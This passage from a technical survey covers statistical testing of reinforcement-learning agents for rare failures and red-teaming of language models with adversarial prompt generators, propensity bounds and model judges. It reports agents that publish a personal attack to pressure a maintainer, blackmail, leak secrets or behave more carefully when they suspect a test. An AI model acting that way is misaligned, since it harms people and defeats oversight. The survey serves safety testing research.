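| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method, before and after | Change | Failure rate afterwards | Other methods that found more crashes |
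|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | −8% | 2.6% | 1 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | −20% | 1.3% | 1 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | 0 | 1.7% | 3 |
| Diffusion model | 773 → 664 | −14% | 1.3% | 4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | −12% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2,418 → 1,414 | −42% | 1.9% | 3 |

A retrained agent needs to be tested with a method that did not supply its training data, for the same reason that the retrained humanoid runner needed a new opponent. Retraining on the crashes from quality-diversity search looks best when the same method tests the agent, but MDPFuzz found 31% more crashes in that agent than in the original, and random testing found 15% more. Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest crashes, produced an agent in which every method found fewer crashes than in the original, with reductions ranging from 2% to 80%.

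In the random tests, retraining seems to have partly replaced old failures with new ones. After retraining on crashes from quality-diversity search, the agent failed from 19 of the 1,000 starts. Kang and colleagues classify 15 of these as regressions, meaning that the original agent had passed from those starts. Retraining thus fixed 12 of the original agent's 16 failures. The other methods showed a similar pattern, although chance may account for some of the changes.

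These numbers are too noisy to rank the methods by their value for repair. After the agent was retrained on crashes from random testing, 12 hours of random testing found 8% fewer crashes, but the failure rate on the 1,000 random starts rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. Both figures measure how often the agent fails from random starts, yet they moved in opposite directions. The crash counts before retraining are also well below those in the main comparison (2,418 compared with 7,330 for quality-diversity search), and Kang and colleagues don't explain why.

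They also used the crashes to train monitors to warn when an episode is about to end badly. Each monitor took 25 consecutive steps from an episode as input. It classified between 93% and 100% of cases correctly, even when the crashes came from a method it had not trained on, and its false-alarm rate was mostly below 1%. These accuracy figures overstate how well the monitors detect crashes, because 70% of the examples were safe and a monitor that never gave a warning would be right 70% of the time. The monitor trained on random testing's crashes was right in 93.2% of cases when tested on CureFuzz's crashes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24%. If 30% of those cases were crashes, it missed about 22% of them. The steps also came from immediately before the crash, when the walker may already have been falling, and a useful monitor would have to warn earlier.

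### Searching for one rare failure

Lin and colleagues chose agents that fail much less often and counted only the tests needed to find the first failure. They repeated each search 20 times. The first row of the table shows how reliable the agents were.

| | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures in 100,000 random tests** | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
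| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion model | 658 | 836 | Over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing spreads its tests evenly and begins where a person expects the task to be hardest. It needed the fewest tests on three of the four tasks. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, none of the other guided methods did better than random testing.

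Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. With random testing, the number of tests to a first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over 20 runs has a standard error of roughly 22%. The gap between 533 and 616 in Lunar Lander is well within that range, but the large gaps in CartPole exceed it.

The counts for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz also leave out the tests run beforehand to supply their starting data. Both methods need results from earlier episodes, so Lin and colleagues first gave them 2,000 random starts that the agent had passed. In CartPole, a tester who collects 2,000 passes at random has about a 99% chance of finding a failure along the way, and could then stop. Even in Mountain Car, where MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, the chance is about 67%.

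The methods rank differently again when compared by time. In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz took 4.7 seconds to find a failure, not counting preparation, while Prior Random Testing took 2.2 seconds, even though it ran more than four times as many tests. In CartPole, MDPFuzz took 466 seconds, random testing took 15, and Prior Random Testing took under 2.

### Why the rankings disagree

The agents tested by Kang and colleagues failed in 1% to 7% of random tests, while those tested by Lin and colleagues failed in 0.06% to 0.23%. A search soon finds a failure when failures are common, and it can use the remaining time to try variations of that failure. When failures are rare, most of the search takes place before the first one is found, and guidance helps only if successful episodes contain hints about where failures are. In CartPole, successful episodes all earn the same reward, so rewards give no such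 hint. In Mountain Car, slow successes surround the failures, which is why MDPFuzz did so well there even though that agent was the most reliable of the four.

Repeated failures also raise the score on Kang and colleagues' measure, because it counts two crashes as distinct if their starts differ slightly. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a raw failure count can be misleading. Their tool learns from an agent's training records to predict an episode step by step, and it runs only the starts that look most dangerous. In a driving task, one version proposed 50 tests, and the agent failed 36.8 of them on average. Of those failures, 33.0 were exact copies of ones already in the training records, and the 3.8 new ones fell into about one group of behaviour. Another version, which only ranked random candidates, found 12.2 new failures in about five groups.

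Xu and colleagues count only new failures, and compare the methods using between 2 and 40 groups of behaviour, with the same groups for every method. In the driving task, several rival tools reached more groups than DreamTest's ranking version when the groups were few and broad, but DreamTest led when they were narrower.

Training records can also be out of date. When Xu and colleagues reran the finished parking agent from recorded starting states, it succeeded in 71 of the roughly 118 cases recorded as failures. A predictor tested against the old records would get credit for predicting failures that no longer happen.

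The comparison allowed each method only 50 simulator runs. In the parking task, MDPFuzz found 0.5 new failures, the same as random testing, while the best version of DreamTest found 14.5. A fuzzer that learns from its own tests has little to learn from in 50 runs, whereas DreamTest starts with all the information in the training records.

Software errors explain part of the disagreement. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz program. In the task with three agents sharing a space, the program stored the final state of each episode instead of its starting state, so later tests began from situations that were already over or nearly over. Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected the errors, then wrote a new version from the published description and gave each method 5,000 tests on seven tasks.

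MDPFuzz beat random testing on six of the tasks, but it never found more failures than a simpler version without the check for unfamiliar sequences. The original study had credited this check with much of the success in long searches. On the aircraft system ACAS Xu, the simpler version found 175% more failures. The check also more than doubled the running time in most tasks. Kang and colleagues used an updated MDPFuzz because of these findings, while Lin and colleagues kept the check on every task except the humanoid.

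On the seventh task, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. Its agent was also the most reliable, failing about 0.5% of the time. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped its failures with four million evenly spaced tests and found dense patches of failures that a good search should have exploited. The two fuzzers did not exploit them, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that guidance can add little when failures are rare.

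The most relevant study for a developer is the one whose agent and budget most resemble their own. Kang and colleagues' results are more useful for an agent that still fails about once every hundred episodes, when the simulator is fast and many hours are available for testing. For a nearly finished agent, the number of tests needed to find a first failure is more relevant. Either comparison should include random testing to show whether guiding the search helped.

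### When a search finds nothing

If n random episodes produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to n failure-free tests from a guided search, even though such a search is meant to find failures faster, because its tests are not random samples.

To see why they don't, let rᵢ be the chance that test number i lands on a failure, given the tests before it. The chance that the whole search finds nothing is

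(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

In random testing, every rᵢ equals the failure probability p, and the 3/n bound follows. In a guided search, rᵢ depends on where the search looks. It can be much higher than p, or zero for every test. The tester can't calculate it without knowing where the failures are.

In 19 of 20 runs on Mountain Car, the diffusion model generated 100,000 tests without finding a failure. Applying the 3/n rule to one of those runs would put the failure probability below 0.003%, but the agent failed in 0.056% of random tests, about 19 times that bound. Random testing found a failure after 2,177 tests on average. The diffusion model's tests had clustered at the edges of the permitted range, while the failures were near the middle.

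When a search finds no fault, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the method finds faults like the one in question, and the number of tests it ran is a poor substitute for that rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a serious fault. If the method finds such faults 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 9%. If it finds half of them, the chance falls only to 33%. If it finds one in 20, as the diffusion model did in Mountain Car, the chance is still 49%.

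### Planting faults to test the search

Developers can estimate that success rate by planting faults. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and the share of planted faults that the tests detect is the mutation score. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) cites earlier research in which this score was a useful indicator of how well tests detect real faults. In its own experiments on systems of cooperating AI agents, tests that exercised most of a system could still miss many of the planted faults. In *AgentAssay* (2026), each planted fault changes exactly one component of an AI agent, such as its instructions or its tools, so it is clear what the tests had to detect.

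A tester could plant a fault in a policy by making the agent choose a harmful action in one small region of states, then check whether the search finds it. The faulty robot on the ledge is an example, since it differs from the careful one only in cell 4. The result applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones, and a tester must plant many faults to be confident in it. Even if a search finds all 20 planted faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 14%.

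### Estimating what is still undiscovered

Another approach estimates the probability that the next test will reveal a new behaviour, called the discovery probability. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a biologist's survey of species, with each program behaviour as a species. A previously unseen failure would also be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next test reveals such a failure is at most the discovery probability.

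A simple estimate of the probability that the next test will show a new behaviour is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this estimate can fail badly when behaviours occur together. In their example, the hundredth test of a program enters a long, rarely used section, and the number of program parts seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one part seen exactly once. Three of the 100 tests do, so their estimate is 3%.

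To apply this to a reinforcement-learning agent, a tester would have to divide the agent's states or trajectories into groups and treat each group as a species. The bound would then hold only if every failure appeared as a new group. A crash in the same group as a near miss would not count as new.

Guidance causes a further problem, because these estimates assume that every test comes from the same distribution. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this holds for a fuzzer that ignores its results but not for a search that learns from them. In a guided search, the chance of finding a given error rises as the search goes on, and Böhme and Liyanage found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimates then substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop orders of magnitude too early. Böhme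 and Liyanage propose estimators that account for the rising chance of finding an error, and *STADS* found that the bias in the standard estimates shrinks as new discoveries become rarer.

Even a perfect estimate of discovery probability describes what the same search would find next, which may differ from what the agent will encounter in use. If a search is confined to a small part of the range, it soon stops finding anything new. Its discovery probability then falls towards zero, and the agent looks safe even if there are unsafe states elsewhere.

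### Weights and random tests

A guided search can support a bound on the failure probability p if the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each test. Suppose that no situation is more than w times as common in ordinary use as in the search. Each test then has at least a p/w chance of finding a failure, and n tests without a failure give a bound on p of about 3w/n. This is a weaker guarantee than n tests drawn from ordinary use would give, although the search improves the estimate of p if it does find failures.

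Importance sampling provides the necessary probabilities because the tester chooses the sampling distribution. But if a search finds no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the weights, so only the limit w gives any protection. In most mutation-based searches, the probability of each test is hard to calculate because it depends on a long chain of earlier results. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests adapting a correction from ecology that weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, but leaves developing such corrections to future research.

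The simplest remedy is to run random tests alongside the search and calculate the bound from those tests alone. On the walker, half of a 12-hour budget would be enough for about 222,000 random episodes. If none of them failed, the failure probability would be bounded below about 1 in 74,000, provided that the benchmark's random starts are distributed like those in ordinary use.

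## The same search applied to language models

Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning. These models pose the same testing problem as a driving agent. If a model encourages self-harm in one reply in a million, a test of several thousand questions will probably miss it, but users sending a billion requests a day would get about a thousand such replies.

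Most of the earlier terms still apply. The model is the policy, the prompt is the starting condition, and a harmful reply is the unsafe state. The function f\*(x) becomes the probability that prompt x produces a harmful reply. But prompts are text, so a tester can't space them evenly over a range, as they could with a cart's position. No formula defines a harmful reply, so another model usually has to judge it. A language model, unlike a simulated walker, may also detect that it is being tested.

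### Likely prompts and new prompts

An adversary can often make a language model misbehave with text that no user would write. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) used adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely failures, to find more natural prompts. Their adversary is a language model that adds a turn to an ordinary conversation. Its reward is

αU(reply) + ζU(turn and reply) + γ · log p(turn) / length.

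U is a rating from 0 to 1, given by the safety model Llama Guard 3, of how unsafe a text is. The second term covers exchanges that are harmful only when read as a whole. In the third, p is the probability that the model under test would have written the adversary's turn itself. The weights α, ζ and γ set the importance of each term.

During training, the adversary writes two possible turns at each point in a conversation. The tested model replies to both, and the adversary learns to prefer the turn with the higher reward. The main test used harmless Reddit conversations and a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet had safety training.

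| Source of the prompts | Unsafe replies | Log-perplexity of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model trained on prompts known to cause toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| People | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Model with no extra training | 2.6% | 3.07 |

Log-perplexity measures how unlikely a text is per token, which is a word or part of a word. ASTPrompter's prompts score 0.6 higher than ordinary continuations. Over 20 tokens, that difference makes a prompt about 160,000 (e¹²) times less likely than an ordinary continuation. The reward therefore keeps the prompts fluent without making them common. Log-perplexity also reflects what the model would write, which may differ from what users write.

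The choice of adversary mattered more than the choice of target model. Each of four models had an average unsafety rating of 0.66 to 0.76 when attacked by adversaries built on Mistral 7B, but only 0.06 to 0.07 when attacked by those built on the much smaller TinyLlama. A tester using only the TinyLlama adversaries would have thought all four models fairly safe.

Reinforcement learning also tends to settle on a few prompts that work. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, addressed this by rewarding novelty, much as Corso and colleagues had done for car crashes. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system in order to test it.) The adversary maximises the average of

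R(y) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)] − λ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

Here R(y) is the toxicity of reply y, and π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the adversary and an ordinary language model would write prompt x. The second term keeps the prompts close to natural language, and the third rewards randomness. B₁ falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as it comes closer to them in meaning. The randomness reward alone increased variety only slightly, because an adversary can keep choosing at random among the same few prompts.

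In tests on two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty rewards produced more toxic replies as well as more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues then attacked a chat version of Llama 2 that had scored 0% on a standard toxicity test, and found 196 prompts that drew replies rated as toxic. However, some of the published examples are odd rather than toxic, so the search also found mistakes by the classifier, not only failures of the model. One reply was that a child can't do anything for a parent, which the classifier rated 85% likely to be toxic. Another was that college football isn't a real activity.

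### Rewards for behaviour that almost never occurs

If a model almost never shows a behaviour, nearly every prompt gives the adversary zero reward, so the adversary can't learn which prompts came closest to producing it. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes this problem at Transluce, a non-profit research lab that trains "investigator" models to search for rare behaviours. Transluce addresses it with the propensity bound, a reward that rises as the behaviour becomes more likely, even if the tested model never shows it during the search.

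Let p(y|x) be the probability that the tested model gives reply y to prompt x, and let S(y), between 0 and 1, be a score for how fully the reply shows the behaviour. The investigator samples replies from a helper model q that shows the behaviour readily, and corrects for the difference by importance sampling. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

log E_p[S(y)] ≥ E_q[log S(y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

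The right-hand side is the basic form of the bound. With it, a tester can distinguish a prompt that works once in a million attempts from one that works once in a billion, even though the tester is unlikely to see either succeed.

Suppose the tested model gives harmful reply A with probability 0.0008 and harmful reply B with probability 0.0002, so the true rate of harmful replies is 0.001. The bound depends heavily on the helper.

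| What the helper writes | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.001 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.0008 |
| A 40%, B 10%, and 50% a harmful reply that the tested model gives once in a trillion | 0.00000006 |

A high bound shows that the prompt is dangerous, but a low one may only mean that the helper misbehaves in a different way from the tested model. Each bound also applies to only one prompt. As Schwettmann points out, these searches find situations that produce a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in real use.

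Transluce used the method on versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. It found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts, according to *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown page that profiles the lab.

A later test, in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, had mixed results. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained investigators to obtain dangerous instructions that models are supposed to refuse. They compared the bound with direct training and with their own method, which trains against a series of altered models that become steadily more like the original. With a separate investigator for each behaviour, the bound achieved almost nothing in 11 of 12 settings, and their own method did best in all 12. They then trained each investigator on eight behaviours at once and tested it on 39 others. The table gives the average success rate per prompt on those 39.

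| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Series of altered models | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Many of the investigators trained with the bound on a single behaviour kept refusing to write prompts. When the team removed the refusals in one setting, only one run in three succeeded, so refusals were only part of the problem. Training on several behaviours may help because the easier ones teach skills that the harder ones need. The team also used a different helper from Transluce's, so the original version may not fail in the same way.

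### From examples to rates

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) at Transluce catalogue over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. Some are fairly harmless, such as making up a user's name or answering an English question in Russian, but others are dangerous, such as encouraging suicide. They used one search that gradually alters prompts, with access to the model's internals, and another that generates and tests prompts in bulk. They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others almost every time.

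These rates apply to the prompts in the catalogue. To estimate the failure probability in use, a developer would also need to know how often users write such prompts. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of request that cause violations, which should make that frequency easier to estimate. A developer can count how many real requests fall into a category, whereas an exact prompt may never recur. If one request in 10,000 belongs to a category and the model fails on 5% of those, the category contributes five failures per million requests.

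Harm can also develop over a conversation. *BLOOM-WILT* describes a search in which the adversary revises its conversational strategy after seeing how earlier attempts scored. This search beat the standard version of the same testing tool in 30 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours. It also changed the models' safety ranking. A ranking from a weak search may therefore reflect how easy each model's failures are to find more than how safe each model is.

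### When a model is the judge

The judge's errors matter more in a search than in random testing, because the adversary earns a reward for every reply that the judge wrongly marks as a failure. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. They replaced such judgements with detailed lists of yes-or-no questions. Human reviewers checked transcripts from the search, and a language model revised the questions wherever the judge disagreed with the reviewers, until the two consistently agreed.

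Human review of the search's findings mainly removes false alarms. The search gets no reward for a harmful reply that the judge fails to flag, so it tends to move away from such replies, and reviewers may never see them. Checking a random sample of the replies the judge did not flag would help catch them.

Burzyński and colleagues scored the same replies again to measure how much the choice of judge mattered. Different judges agreed on whether a reply counted as a success in 78% to 90% of cases, while two runs of the same judge agreed in 93%. The judges seemed to differ in how strictly they checked technical accuracy. A judge that was also the model under test tended to score the replies higher than the other judges did. The team notes that agreement does not prove a verdict is correct, since all the judges may share a mistake.

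When a behaviour is rare, even a small error rate in the judge can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If the true rate is 0.1%, then 100,000 random replies contain 100 harmful ones, and the judge flags those and 999 others. Only 9% of the flagged replies are harmful, and the judge overstates the failure rate 11-fold.

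### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer can also estimate rare failures without searching for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a random sample of prompts and measures each one's "elicitation probability", its term for f\*(x). Even if no prompt in the sample reliably causes a failure, the prompts most likely to cause one show how quickly the risk grows with the number of prompts.

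The method works as follows:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
3. Extend the line to a larger n to forecast the most dangerous of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the tail approaches this shape.

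Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, of which the top 1% each succeed at least once per million attempts and the best succeeds once per 10,000. The line then gives these forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

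Users may also see failures when no single prompt is especially dangerous, because small risks add up over many prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for harmful instructions about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk from the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

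Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

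The team also tried forecasting whether different job instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, though a model's answers may not match what it does when it is able to act.

Unlike the 3/n bound, a forecast uses information from replies that passed. But it is not guaranteed to hold, because it assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample. It also needs test prompts that resemble the ones the model receives in use, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts to the model. Both methods need a random sample, so neither can use prompts from a guided search.

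Another shortcut is to test altered versions of the model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* blends a model's word probabilities with those of a version that complies more readily with harmful requests. It measures how often several blends comply, then extrapolates to estimate how often the unaltered model would. Uesato and colleagues similarly used weaker versions of an agent to learn about the finished one. Both methods are less reliable if the altered or weaker version fails for different reasons than the original.

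### Agents that use tools

A language model that can send messages, run code or change files can do more damage than one that only writes replies. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib who had rejected its code, to pressure them into reversing the decision. In the summer of 2026, the company ran simulations with agents from six developers to look for similar behaviour.

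Some failures are easier to define when a model uses tools. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file or sent a secret to an outside address, without asking a judge whether the text was harmful. Other cases still need judgement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts misbehaviour as severe if it is blatant and persistent, shows evidence of malicious intent, or has serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. Two judges could easily disagree about whether misbehaviour is blatant and persistent.

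Testing a model in only one kind of situation can give a misleading result. *From 8B to frontier* reports tests in which the small model Qwen 2.5 7B never resorted to blackmail but leaked secrets 49% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 leaked secrets in 98% of cases and resorted to blackmail in 94%, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in at most 1% of cases in every condition. The scenarios were fixed, and no adversary adapted them to each model. The recent models handled these scenarios well, but a search might still find others that they handle badly.

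### If the model suspects a test

All the methods in this section assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in the same situation in use. That assumption is safe for a controller balancing a pole on a cart. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about AI testing, and it may detect that a scenario is contrived and behave more carefully.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test episodes and never misbehaves when it does, but misbehaves in 2% of the others. The measured failure rate is then 0.2%, but if the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate is 2%. Only a tenth of the episodes show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so 3,000 clean episodes support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in ordinary use, instead of 0.1%. Even this assumes that the unsuspected tests are typical of real use. Tests can also overestimate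 the failure rate, since a model that thinks its actions have no real effects may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

A guided search can make the problem worse, because an adversary that looks for dramatic failures may drift towards dramatic situations, which are more likely to look like tests. Rewarding likely text, as Hardy and colleagues did, helps only partly, because a scenario can be implausible even when every sentence in it is natural. In *From 8B to frontier*, the newest models behaved well even when told that no human would review their actions, but telling them this may itself suggest a test.

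Testers can compare behaviour in more and less realistic versions of a scenario, and look for signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. A difference between the versions would suggest that this suspicion affects behaviour. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The written reasoning may also leave out things that affect the model's choice. Records of real use avoid artificial scenarios, but they show a failure only after it has happened.
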